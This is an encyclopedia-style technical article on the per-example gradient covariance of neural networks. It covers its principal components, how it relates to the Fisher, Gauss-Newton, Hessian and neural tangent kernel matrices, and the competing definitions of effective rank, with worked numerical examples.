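# Effective rank and principal components of gradient covariance in trained neural networks

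## Per-example gradients, covariance and principal components

The gradient covariance of a neural network is a matrix that summarises how the network's output or error responds to small changes in its parameters over a set of examples. Its eigenvectors are directions in parameter space, and its eigenvalues measure the strength of the response along each direction. Computing them is principal component analysis (PCA) applied to gradients. Researchers have used this method to study how training proceeds and, more recently, to look for what a trained network has learned.

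### The gradient of a single example

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Most of a network's parameters, which number in the billions in a large language model, are weights that multiply the signals passing from one layer to the next. Given an input x and parameters θ, the network computes an output f(x, θ). In an image classifier, or in a language model that predicts the next word, the output is a list of scores, usually called logits, with one for each option. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

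Training also needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer (the label). This loss is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows large as the probability approaches zero. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters in many small steps to reduce the average loss.

A per-example gradient is the vector of derivatives of the loss, or of one output, on one example with respect to each of the network's P parameters. If g is the gradient of an output and the parameters change by a small vector δ, that output changes by about g·δ, the sum of the products of matching entries. This first-order approximation treats the output as linear in the parameters near their current values, so it holds only for small steps.

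The gradients of the loss and of the network's outputs can differ greatly in size. By the chain rule, the loss gradient is a weighted sum of the output gradients. With softmax and cross-entropy loss, the weight on the correct logit's gradient is the probability of the correct class minus one. When that probability reaches 0.99, the weight is −0.01, so the loss gradient is close to zero, although the logit may be as sensitive to the parameters as it was earlier in training.

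### From gradients to a spectrum

To study many examples together, researchers compute a gradient for each example in a probe set of N and stack the gradients as the rows of an N × P matrix G. *Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026), a study of language-model training, builds such a matrix from 512 held-out text sequences, with columns only for the parameters of a single weight matrix near the end of the network. Each row is the gradient of the average loss over a whole sequence, which in the paper's later models is 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Researchers choose what counts as one example, and a single row can combine the gradients of many predictions.

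The gradient covariance, C = GᵀG/N, is the average over examples of the outer product of each gradient with itself. Its (i, j) entry is the average of gᵢgⱼ. Each diagonal entry is therefore the mean squared gradient of one parameter, and each off-diagonal entry measures how the gradients of two parameters align across examples. The standard definition of covariance subtracts the mean first, but some researchers skip this step for gradients, and several related matrices are called the gradient covariance.

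C is useful because δᵀCδ is, to first order, the mean squared change that a small step δ produces over the probe set, since it equals the average of (g·δ)² over that set.

An eigenvector v of C satisfies Cv = λv, so C scales v by the eigenvalue λ without turning it. This eigenvalue is the mean squared change in the outputs per unit of squared step length along v. The leading eigenvector is therefore the direction in which a step of fixed length changes the outputs most. Each later eigenvector is the direction that changes them most among those perpendicular to all earlier ones. Ordinary PCA has the same structure. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) describes the method as creating uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance. The spectrum is the full list of eigenvalues, largest first. Numerical work often computes the singular values of G instead; squaring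 them and dividing by N gives the eigenvalues of C.

The diagonal of the covariance alone does not show how many directions are active or where they point. If two examples have gradients (1,1) and (−1,−1) with respect to two parameters, every entry of the covariance is 1, and the diagonal suggests two active parameters. But the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, so there is only one active direction, and it lies along neither parameter's axis. Raising both parameters together changes the outputs, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves them unchanged.

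### Four gradients worked through by hand

Suppose a network has three parameters and the probe set has four examples. The table gives each example's output gradient and the first-order change in its output when one parameter rises by 0.1.

| Example | Gradient | θ₁ up by 0.1 | θ₂ up by 0.1 | θ₃ up by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 0) | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (−2, 0, 0) | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | +0.1 | 0 |
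| 4 | (0, −1, 0) | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |

The gradients sum to zero, so subtracting the mean changes nothing. The squared entries average (4+4+0+0)/4 = 2 for the first parameter, (0+0+1+1)/4 = 0.5 for the second and 0 for the third. No gradient has more than one non-zero entry, so the off-diagonal covariances are zero and the covariance matrix is diag(2, 0.5, 0). Its eigenvectors are the three parameter axes.

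The gradients vary along two directions, with θ₁ accounting for 80% of the total variance of 2.5 and θ₂ for 20%. The effective rank, which counts directions but gives weaker ones less weight, is about 1.65. The third parameter, θ₃, has no effect to first order, but a larger step could still change the output. For example, an output that contains θ₃² has zero slope at θ₃ = 0 but changes once θ₃ moves far enough.

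Comparing examples instead of parameters gives the same non-zero spectrum. The inner products between all pairs of gradients form a 4 × 4 matrix, GGᵀ, whose non-zero eigenvalues are 8 and 2. Dividing by N = 4 gives 2 and 0.5 again. Each eigenvector assigns a number to each example. The eigenvector for the larger eigenvalue is proportional to (1, −1, 0, 0), and the one for the smaller is proportional to (0, 0, 1, −1). So the gradients of examples 1 and 2 have opposite signs along the direction θ₁, and the other two gradients have no component along it. The same is true of examples 3 and 4 along θ₂. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, starts from the fact that an eigenvector that maps every data point to a number has the right form to be a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network computes and uses.

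Researchers often interpret the number of sizeable eigenvalues in such a spectrum, here two, as the number of things the network distinguishes among the examples, and the leading eigenvectors as showing what those things are. "Distinguishes" is meant narrowly here. It means that some small change of parameters moves the outputs on two examples by different amounts.

Neither interpretation follows from the algebra. The simplest network with the gradients in the table is linear, with output θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃, so its gradient on any example is the input itself. For that network, the zero eigenvalue is zero only because all four inputs have a third component of zero. If we add a fifth input, (0, 0, 3), the eigenvalues without centring become 1.6, 0.4 and 1.8, so the direction that had the zero eigenvalue now has the largest. With centring, its eigenvalue is 1.44, the second largest.

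The eigenvectors are also not unique when eigenvalues are tied. If the gradients of examples 3 and 4 had been (0, 2, 0) and (0, −2, 0), both nonzero eigenvalues would be 2, and any two perpendicular directions in the plane of θ₁ and θ₂ would be equally good eigenvectors. There would still be two principal components with nonzero variance, but we could not single out their directions within that plane.

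### Activation variance and output sensitivity

Interpretability researchers more often apply PCA to activations, the numbers a network computes internally when it processes an input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, describes the usual method, which is to collect activation vectors from one layer, subtract their mean and find the perpendicular directions of greatest variance. The survey calls this fast and stable but lists serious drawbacks. Much of the interesting information depends on context, and variance alone does not capture it. Features also overlap, whereas principal components have to be perpendicular. On recent benchmarks, PCA did worse than most alternatives at both detecting concepts and steering a model's behaviour. Using gradients instead of activations may help with the variance problem but not with the overlap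 problem, because the eigenvectors of a gradient covariance are also perpendicular.

A layer with two activations shows the difference. Let h₁ take the values 10 and −10 equally often, let h₂ independently take the values 1 and −1, and let the output be 3h₂. The activation covariance is diag(100, 1), so PCA assigns 99% of the variance to h₁, which the output ignores. The gradient of the output with respect to the activations is (0, 3) on every example. Its uncentred covariance is diag(0, 9), which puts all the weight on h₂. (Centring would be a mistake here. The gradient never varies, so subtracting its mean leaves nothing.)

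In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) first run PCA on a layer's activations, drop the directions with almost no variance and rescale the rest to equal variance. They then collect the gradients of every feature in the next layer with respect to the current layer, over all data points, and run an uncentred PCA on these gradients. This second step is designed to remove directions that vary a good deal but have no influence on the next layer.

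*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) expresses the importance of a direction as its variance times its sensitivity, of which PCA of activations captures only the variance. In the example, the importance is 100 × 0 = 0 for h₁ and 1 × 9 = 9 for h₂. The importance of h₂ equals the variance of the output.

The contrast is less clear for gradients taken over parameters. The same output is w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 3. Its gradient with respect to the weights is (h₁, h₂), so the gradient covariance is the same as the activation covariance, diag(100, 1). The first entry is large because a slight increase in w₁ would let the large swings of h₁ into the output, but this is not evidence that the network uses h₁ now. For a weight deeper in the network, the derivative is the activation entering the weight times the sensitivity of everything downstream, so parameter gradients mix the two.

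The directions in which a model's activations vary most can have little effect on its output. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, examined six language models, including GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with a 768-dimensional internal state. In its final layer, two directions hold 90% of the activation variance. Quemy moved the final state the same small distance along different directions and measured the change in the predicted next-token distribution in nats (a unit of information). The change averaged 0.56 nats for random directions and was 0.12 nats for the eight directions of highest variance. It was 6.0 nats for the eight leading directions of the Fisher matrix, which is the covariance of log-probability gradients, taken here with respect to the state.

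Deleting directions gave similar results. Removing the variation along the two dominant directions did not hurt the model's performance on a sample passage. Keeping only the top 32 directions, which hold 99% of the variance, raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) from 29.3 to 269.

GPT-2 is an extreme case. In the final layers of two other models, Pythia-70m and Qwen2.5, the variance is spread widely, and 32 directions that Quemy chose by variance preserved the predictions about as well as 32 chosen by their effect on the logits. Sensitivity also depends on which later computation uses the state. At a middle layer of GPT-2, keeping 64 directions chosen for their effect on the final readout gave a perplexity of 264, compared with 130 for 64 chosen by variance. Quemy then measured sensitivity through the layers that follow and averaged it over text positions, but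 the resulting ranking only tied with PCA. Quemy's explanation is that each position has its own sensitive directions and the average blurs them. The same problem could affect any method that averages gradients over a dataset.

*Variance Is Not Importance* also finds 90% of the variance in two of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, but after an early block. It reports roughly uniform sensitivity across dimensions and concludes that importance is spread broadly. This does not follow from its own formula, because multiplying concentrated variance by uniform sensitivity gives concentrated importance. Quemy's steering results suggest that sensitivity is very uneven, at least in the final layer. Averaging over tokens, or measuring along the coordinate axes, may have hidden this unevenness.

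### Where the practice came from

Running PCA on sensitivities predates current language models. *Deep learning of fMRI big data* (2015) applied it to a network that classifies brain scans. It defines a "principal sensitivity map" as the direction in input space to which the log-probability of a class responds most, and notes that replacing the sensitivity matrix with the data covariance gives ordinary PCA.

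Parameter gradients have a longer history in the study of loss surfaces, where the central object is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian describes how sharply the loss curves around a trained network. When the network fits every example perfectly, the Hessian reduces to a sum of products of output gradients, and for squared error that sum is the gradient covariance up to a constant. McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, applied this to interpretability by relating the width of a minimum to the features inside the network.

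The table of inner products between examples comes from kernel theory, where it is called the neural tangent kernel. It describes training exactly when the parameters barely move from their starting values. Lin computes the same table for networks whose parameters have moved far from those values, where the theory no longer applies, and calls the link to features a theoretically motivated conjecture.

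Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) give another reason to study parameters. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, they argue that activations show which features a network extracts but little about how it extracts them. They assume that most parameter directions don't matter for any one input, like θ₃ in the worked example, and look for directions that matter for some inputs but not others. Unlike principal components, these directions need not be perpendicular, but a few of them must be enough to reconstruct each gradient. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) also breaks training gradients into sparse components, across all layers at once.

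A related method averages the derivatives without squaring them. The "Jacobian lens" in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages an internal activation's effect on the model's present and future outputs over a thousand prompts, then uses that mean to list the words the activation makes the model more likely to produce. A mean keeps the sign of an effect, which a covariance discards, but effects of opposite sign cancel. The mean of the four gradients in the table is zero, although two of the three parameters matter.

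## The different matrices called gradient covariance

Researchers use "gradient covariance" and similar names for several matrices. Some are computed from gradients of a network output and others from gradients of the loss, where the labels may come from the dataset or from the network itself. A feature can account for most of the variance in one of these matrices and almost none in another, even for the same network and examples.

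### Prediction error in the loss gradient

Consider a network with one output f and the squared-error loss ½(f − y)², where y is the label. By the chain rule, the loss gradient is (f − y)∇f, which is the output gradient multiplied by the prediction error. Averaging the outer products of each kind of gradient over N examples gives two matrices:

- the output-gradient covariance, (1/N) Σ ∇fₙ∇fₙᵀ
- the loss-gradient covariance, (1/N) Σ (fₙ − yₙ)² ∇fₙ∇fₙᵀ

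The output-gradient covariance measures how much a small change in the parameters changes the outputs, and it can be computed without labels. The loss-gradient covariance measures how much the same change affects the losses of individual examples, and it weights each example by its squared error.

A classifier has one logit per class, so its output gradients on one example form a matrix J with one row per class. With softmax and cross-entropy, the loss gradient is Jᵀ(p − e), where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and e is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) write the final layer's loss gradient as the outer product of the error vector p − e and the activations entering the layer. Two images with nearly the same activations can therefore have very different final-layer loss gradients if their labels differ.

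The four gradients from the earlier example show how much the error factor can change the covariance. Their output-gradient covariance is diag(2, 0.5, 0), with 80% of the variance along θ₁. Suppose the network fits examples 1 and 2 well, with errors of 0.1, and examples 3 and 4 badly, with errors of 1. The loss gradients of the first two shrink to (0.2, 0, 0) and (−0.2, 0, 0), and the loss-gradient covariance is diag(0.02, 0.5, 0). θ₁'s share of the variance drops from 80% to under 4%, although θ₁ affects the outputs as much as before. In general, a feature that only well-fitted examples use contributes little to the loss-gradient covariance, even though the network still computes it.

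If all errors shrink by the same factor, the eigenvalues shrink in proportion and the effective rank stays the same, but uneven fitting distorts it. Bathula and Joshi trained image classifiers on data with some deliberately wrong labels and tracked the effective rank of the final-layer loss gradients. It rose while the networks memorised the wrong labels and fell once they had fitted them. The peak was about 29 with clean labels and 97 when 60% of the labels were wrong. They attribute the rise to wrong labels adding variance in directions that previously had little or none. Fitting an example removes its loss gradient but leaves its output gradient in place, so the later fall doesn't necessarily mean that the networks stopped distinguishing anything they had distinguished before.

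Language models seldom reach such small errors on every token, because the next token is often uncertain. The loss gradients that Liu and colleagues compute on held-out text should therefore shrink mainly at predictable tokens, such as the end of a long word.

### The Fisher, Gauss-Newton and Hessian matrices

The Fisher matrix also contains loss gradients, but it replaces the dataset's label with every label the network might predict, each weighted by its predicted probability. For a softmax classifier the average over labels works out to

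F = (1/N) Σ Jₙᵀ (diag(pₙ) − pₙpₙᵀ) Jₙ.

To second order, a small parameter step δ changes the model's predicted distribution by ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher matrix and the change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another). The empirical Fisher uses the dataset's labels instead of labels sampled from the model, so for a log-probability loss it equals the uncentred loss-gradient covariance.

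The Hessian measures the curvature of the average loss, and it splits into two parts:

H = (1/N) Σ Jₙᵀ Bₙ Jₙ + (1/N) Σ (error × second derivatives of the outputs).

Here B contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The first part is the Gauss-Newton matrix. For squared error, B is the identity, so the Gauss-Newton matrix is the output-gradient covariance. For softmax with cross-entropy, B is diag(p) − ppᵀ, so the Gauss-Newton matrix is the Fisher matrix. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) gives the general condition under which the Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices agree, which covers both losses. It also bounds the difference between the Gauss-Newton matrix and the Hessian by the size of the errors.

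The matrices are easy to compare for a classifier with two classes and a single logit. Each matrix is then an average of the same outer products ∇f∇fᵀ, weighted by a different function of the probability the network gives to the correct label.

| Probability of the correct label | Weight in the output-gradient covariance | Weight in the Fisher | Weight in the loss-gradient covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
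| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |

The Fisher needs no labels, but it still gives little weight to confident examples. Their weight shrinks in proportion to 1 − p in the Fisher and to (1 − p)² in the loss-gradient covariance. The last row shows a confident mistake, which the Fisher weights exactly like a confident success. Only the output-gradient covariance keeps every example at full weight, but it also counts a change in a logit from 10 to 11 as heavily as one from 0 to 1, although the first hardly alters the prediction.

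Cross-entropy also weakens the usual reason for equating the Gauss-Newton matrix with the Hessian. As the fit improves, the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian and the error-weighted remainder both shrink in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct class. The remainder therefore need not become small relative to the Gauss-Newton part.

The names do not reliably identify which matrix an author has computed. Kunstner and colleagues point out that statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for what machine-learning researchers call the Fisher, because the inputs are samples even if the labels come from the model. *Neural Spectrum Alignment* (2019) uses "empirical Fisher" for the output-gradient matrix. *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) defines the Gauss-Newton matrix without the factor B, which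 makes it the output-gradient matrix even for a softmax classifier.

### Parameters by parameters, or examples by examples

Let G be the matrix whose rows are the output gradients. The unscaled covariance is GᵀG, which has entries for pairs of parameters, and the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) is GGᵀ, which has entries for pairs of examples.

The two matrices always have the same non-zero eigenvalues, as they did in the four-gradient example. Suppose GᵀGv = λv, with v of length one and λ above zero. Multiplying both sides by G gives GGᵀ(Gv) = λ(Gv), so Gv is an eigenvector of the kernel with the same eigenvalue. The squared length of Gv is vᵀGᵀGv = λ, so the unit eigenvector is u = Gv/√λ. The same argument in the other direction gives v = Gᵀu/√λ.

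In that example the leading direction is v = (1, 0, 0), and Gv = (2, −2, 0, 0), which has length √8. Dividing Gv by its length gives u = (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2, which is the kernel's eigenvector for the eigenvalue 8, as before. The same calculation applies to the eigenvalue 2.

*Neural Spectrum Alignment* explains that, for each pair, moving the parameters along v changes the outputs along u. The entries of u therefore show which examples' outputs change and with what sign. For example, raising θ₁ by 0.1 changes the four outputs by 0.1 × √8 × u = (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0), which matches the earlier table.

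Since u has one entry per example, a researcher can compare it with a property such as "this text contains a past-tense verb". Lin extends the score to a new input x by multiplying each entry of u by the kernel between that entry's example and x, then summing the results. By the definition of the kernel, this sum equals √λ (v·g(x)), which is the new example's gradient projected onto the principal direction and rescaled. For a new example with gradient (1, 3, 0), the score on the leading eigenvector is √8 × 1, or about 2.8. The sign of the scores is arbitrary, because −u is also an eigenvector.

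The vector u is only a candidate feature, because any list of N numbers has the same form, including one that mixes several properties. Finding out whether leading eigenvectors match known features requires experiments.

The duality also saves much computation. For a model with a billion parameters, the covariance has 10¹⁸ entries, while the kernel for 512 examples and one output has about 262,000. With several outputs, Lin either takes one class at a time or treats every pair of example and class as a row of G, which makes the kernel NC × NC for C classes. For 1,000 examples, 100 classes and 100 million parameters, Lin estimates that G alone would take 40,000 GB of memory. The usual solution is to multiply vectors by Gᵀ and then by G without storing G.

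The kernel of the whole network is the sum of one kernel per layer, so researchers can also examine layers separately. Lou, Mingard and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, show that in a fully connected network each layer's kernel is an entry-by-entry product of two factors. For each pair of examples, one factor compares the activations entering the layer, and the other compares the output's sensitivity to the layer.

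Loss gradients also have a kernel, and for squared error its entry for examples n and m is the eNTK entry multiplied by the prediction errors on both examples. If the network fits an example perfectly, that example's row and column are all zeros, so its score is zero on every eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue.

### Subtracting the mean gradient

If ḡ is the mean gradient, the centred covariance is the uncentred one minus ḡḡᵀ, so the two agree when the mean is zero. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, note that the mean loss gradient is zero at any point where the average loss is stationary. A trained network usually meets this condition only if the probe set is the training set. Even then, the mean is not zero under weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), because training stops where the mean loss gradient balances the penalty.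 There is no reason to expect output gradients to have a small mean, since training does not push it towards zero.

Suppose each of the four outputs also rises by 10 per unit of θ₃, so the gradients become (2, 0, 10), (−2, 0, 10), (0, 1, 10) and (0, −1, 10). The uncentred covariance is diag(2, 0.5, 100). Its leading direction holds 98% of the variance but doesn't distinguish between the examples, because all four have the same score along it. The effective rank falls from 1.65 to 1.14. Centring removes the common part and restores diag(2, 0.5, 0).

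The same effect can produce a large outlier eigenvalue. *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019) analyses wide networks with random weights, using a kernel in which every example has the same squared gradient length κ₁ and every pair has the same inner product κ₂. The largest eigenvalue of that kernel is κ₁ + (N − 1)κ₂, and all the others are κ₁ − κ₂. With 500 examples, κ₁ = 1 and κ₂ = 0.5, the largest is 250.5 and the other 499 are 0.5. The outlier accounts for about half of the total variance and reflects only what all the gradients share, so subtracting the mean removes it.

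When the mean is not perpendicular to the directions in which examples differ, the leading uncentred eigenvector points roughly along the mean, and the later ones are also distorted because they must be perpendicular to it. However, centring removes any sensitivity that every example shares, even one that the network relies on, as in the earlier example with two activations. Bathula and Joshi centre because they want to study how gradients spread across examples. Liu and colleagues do not centre, so their spectrum includes the average update, which suits their question of how concentrated the update is.

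### When the empirical Fisher is a good substitute

Many researchers compute the empirical Fisher and interpret it as the Fisher or the Hessian. *Complete-SVD* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, justifies this by arguing that the correct label matters most for the loss. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) instead argues that the gradient covariance should approximate both the Fisher and the Hessian of the expected loss near the true parameters of a statistical model, because the two are equal at those parameters.

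Kunstner and colleagues object that "near the true parameters" is a much stronger condition than "near a minimum", because the model must be able to represent the true distribution of labels and there must be enough data, relative to the model's capacity, to find it. Large networks can fit their training labels almost perfectly, which drives every loss gradient towards zero. High accuracy also does not guarantee that the empirical Fisher matches the Fisher. In their logistic-regression examples, the two matched in a correctly specified model with 73% accuracy but not in misspecified models with at least 85% accuracy.

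Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, prove a weaker sufficient condition. The gradient covariance, Fisher and Hessian coincide if the network is calibrated (its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies) and its errors and uncertainty are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs. The weights in the two-class table show why calibration matters. Take a large group of examples on which the network gives one class a probability of 0.99:

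- If it is right on 99% of them, the average weight in the loss-gradient covariance is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.98, or 0.0099, the same as in the Fisher.
- If it is right on all of them, as with memorised training data, the average is 0.0001, a hundred times too small.
- If it is right on only 90%, as can happen on new data, the average is about 0.098, ten times too large.

This agrees with a result of Shoham and colleagues. When a network overfits, the ratio of the covariance's trace to the Hessian's trace tends to zero on the training set, but grows without limit on new data if the network makes confident mistakes.

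The mismatch can affect directions as well as scale. Thomas and colleagues give the example of estimating a dataset's mean by minimising squared distance. The Hessian and the Fisher are both the identity matrix, so no direction stands out. The loss-gradient covariance is the covariance of the data, which can favour some directions over others, and more data does not make the matrices agree. This limits what we can conclude from *Affect and Effect* (2026), where the empirical Fisher approached the Fisher after about 500 samples of brain-wave recordings. That number comes from one dataset and model, and even there the Fisher could be a poor substitute for the Hessian.

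In trained networks, the directions tend to agree better than this example suggests. Thomas and colleagues shrank images to 7 × 7 pixels so that they could compute all three matrices exactly for five small architectures. The matrices started out unaligned but soon reached a very high cosine similarity, though the covariance was larger in scale than the other two. But large eigenvalues dominate the cosine similarity between matrices, so this result gives little information about the bulk of the spectrum.

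Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They observe that the covariance cannot in general be strictly proportional to the Hessian, since doubling the loss doubles the Hessian but quadruples the covariance. They also express the covariance in the Hessian's eigenvectors. In a convolutional network trained on small colour images, the average correlation between different directions was 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation. The match can look worse than random by a more standard measure, which they attribute to that measure magnifying small mismatches among the largest eigenvalues.

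Along the shared directions, the variance of the gradients grew as a power of the curvature. The exponent was close to 1 for squared error and higher for cross-entropy, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it lies between 1 and 2 wherever such a power law holds. An exponent above 1 makes the covariance's effective rank lower than the Hessian's, even if the two matrices have the same eigenvectors. For example, if the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0.5 and the exponent is 2, the covariance has eigenvalues proportional to 4 and 0.25. The larger share rises from 80% to 94%, and the effective rank drops from 1.65 to 1.25. The loss-gradient covariance may therefore show the leading directions of curvature fairly well, but its effective rank is a poor estimate of how many there are.

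Training methods that invert the matrix have the opposite problem. Natural gradient descent multiplies each update by the inverse of the Fisher. Wu and colleagues show that if the empirical Fisher is used instead, each update reduces the loss on every example by the same amount, however well the network already fits that example. A well-fitted example has a tiny gradient, so reducing its loss by that amount requires a large step along the gradient. Well-fitted examples, which disappear from the leading eigenvectors, therefore dominate the inverse. Wu and colleagues correct this by rescaling each example according to its logit error. When fine-tuning language and image models, their corrected updates were closer to the true natural gradient than updates using the ordinary empirical Fisher.

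A researcher who wants the Fisher can often avoid substituting the empirical Fisher for it. Kunstner and colleagues point out that sampling one label per example from the model's own predictions gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher and takes the same amount of computation as the empirical Fisher.

### Averaged gradients and gradients over time

The singular values of a layer's average gradient are different from the eigenvalues of its gradient covariance. The gradient for one layer has the same shape as its weight matrix, so its average over the dataset is a matrix with its own singular values. These show how many independent patterns the next full-dataset update would add to the layer, but not how the gradients differ between examples. If a dataset consists of two examples with opposite, non-zero gradients, the average is zero, but the covariance has a non-zero eigenvalue. If every example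 has the 2 × 2 identity matrix as its gradient, the average has two equal singular values, but the uncentred covariance has only one non-zero eigenvalue and the centred covariance has none.

A related confusion comes from averaging gradients over a batch before squaring them. For a random batch of B examples, the expected outer product of the average gradient is ḡḡᵀ + S/B, where ḡ is the mean gradient and S is the centred covariance. Larger batches therefore give more weight to the mean and less to the differences between examples. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) found this shortcut in popular software for elastic weight consolidation, a method that uses the diagonal of the Fisher to protect important parameters when a network learns a new task. On a sequence of image-classification tasks, accuracy was 84.9% with the exact Fisher, 83.3%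 with the empirical Fisher, 83.4% with the batched version and 69.5% without protection. The gap between the exact and empirical versions is only about 1.6 standard errors if the runs are independent. On an easier benchmark, the best accuracies were almost identical, but the batched version needed a penalty orders of magnitude stronger than the exact one.

A similar matrix comes from stacking gradients or optimizer updates from successive training steps. Each row comes from a network with different parameters, so the spectrum reflects both differences between examples and changes in the network. Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps a running average of squared gradients, but it squares batch averages rather than the gradients of individual examples, and it also combines them across steps. With the default setting of 0.999, it averages over about 1,000 steps. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel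 and colleagues, 2025) gives 10,000, but a squared gradient's weight falls to 37% of its initial value after 1,000 steps. The paper reports that this average performed about as well as the diagonal of the empirical Fisher in six settings, including the merging of separately trained models. Those tasks need only a rough importance for each parameter. Recovering principal directions requires off-diagonal entries, which Adam's average lacks, so these results are not evidence that it could replace a covariance spectrum.

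| Object | Needs dataset labels? | What it is blind to |
|---|---|---|
| Output-gradient covariance, or eNTK | No | Whether an output is correct, and whether a change in a logit alters the prediction |
| Loss-gradient covariance, uncentred (empirical Fisher) | Yes | Well-fitted examples and features that only they use |
| Loss-gradient covariance, centred | Yes | The same, and any sensitivity that all examples share |
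| Fisher | No | With softmax, examples on which the network is confident, right or wrong |
| Gauss-Newton | No, for squared error and softmax cross-entropy | Second derivatives of the outputs; with softmax, also confident examples |
| Hessian | Yes, in general | Slopes of the loss, and curvatures of opposite sign that cancel between examples |
| Singular values of one averaged layer gradient | Yes | Differences between examples, and gradients that cancel |
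| Gradients or updates stacked over training | Yes | Which variation comes from the examples and which from changes in the network |

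## Effective rank: what it counts and how it is estimated

Effective rank summarizes the eigenvalues of a gradient covariance in one number. Ordinary rank, the number of non-zero eigenvalues, is of little use here because measured gradients nearly always differ slightly in every available direction, so their rank usually equals the number of examples. Effective rank gives weak directions less weight. Researchers use several definitions, and their results can differ by a factor of ten or more on the same gradients.

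### The entropy definition

The standard definition comes from signal processing. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), wanted a version of rank that varies smoothly, because common optimisation methods cannot minimise a quantity that takes only whole-number values. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to one. The effective rank is e raised to the power H, where H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ is the Shannon entropy of the shares and a share of zero contributes nothing.

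The four gradients in the earlier example have covariance diag(2, 0.5, 0), so the shares are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The entropy is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500, and the effective rank is e^0.5, or about 1.65.

If r eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the entropy is log r and the effective rank is r. Roy and Vetterli prove that the effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. It equals 1 only when one eigenvalue is non-zero, and the ordinary rank only when all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal.

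They also explain what a fractional effective rank means. Suppose random vectors have variances 2, 0.5 and 0 along three axes. If we multiply one component from each of R such independent vectors, in every possible combination, 2ᴿ of the products have non-zero variance. As R grows, roughly 1.65ᴿ of them carry nearly all the variance, so each vector contributes 1.65 significant dimensions on average.

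Roy and Vetterli show that the effective rank of a sum of covariance matrices is at most the sum of their effective ranks. This bound applies when a researcher pools two probe sets without centring. The pooled set's effective rank can still be lower than the larger of the two separate values, because one set may add variance to a direction that was already strong.

### Other definitions

*Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020), a tutorial for psychologists, shows that the entropy definition and its main alternatives belong to one family, based on the Rényi entropies. The member of order q is (Σ pₖ^q)^(1/(1−q)), where pₖ is the kth eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues (the trace). This becomes the entropy definition as q approaches 1, the participation ratio (Σλ)²/Σλ² at q = 2, and the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue as q goes to infinity. Higher orders give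 more weight to large eigenvalues, so raising q never increases the result.

Many researchers instead count the leading components needed to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 80% or 90%. Del Giudice describes such rules as often arbitrary.

The table shows the value each definition gives for the four example gradients, computed first from the eigenvalues of the covariance and then from the singular values of G, the matrix whose rows are the gradients.

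| Definition | From the eigenvalues of C | From the singular values of G |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.65 | 1.89 |
| Participation ratio | 1.47 | 1.80 |
| Sum over largest | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| Components for 80% of the total | 1 | 2 |
| Components for 90% of the total | 2 | 2 |

The two columns differ because the eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the singular values. The eigenvalues are in the ratio 4 to 1 and the singular values 2 to 1, and the more even ratio gives a higher effective rank. Roy and Vetterli state their definition for the singular values of any matrix, so it applies to both columns, giving 1.65 for C and 1.89 for G. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026), a study of a web-browsing agent, cites Roy and Vetterli and uses covariance eigenvalues, while Liu and colleagues analyse the singular values of G. Figures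 from papers with different conventions are not comparable, and they can differ by much more than in this example. For 1,000 eigenvalues proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the entropy definition gives about 180 from the eigenvalues and about 790 from the singular values.

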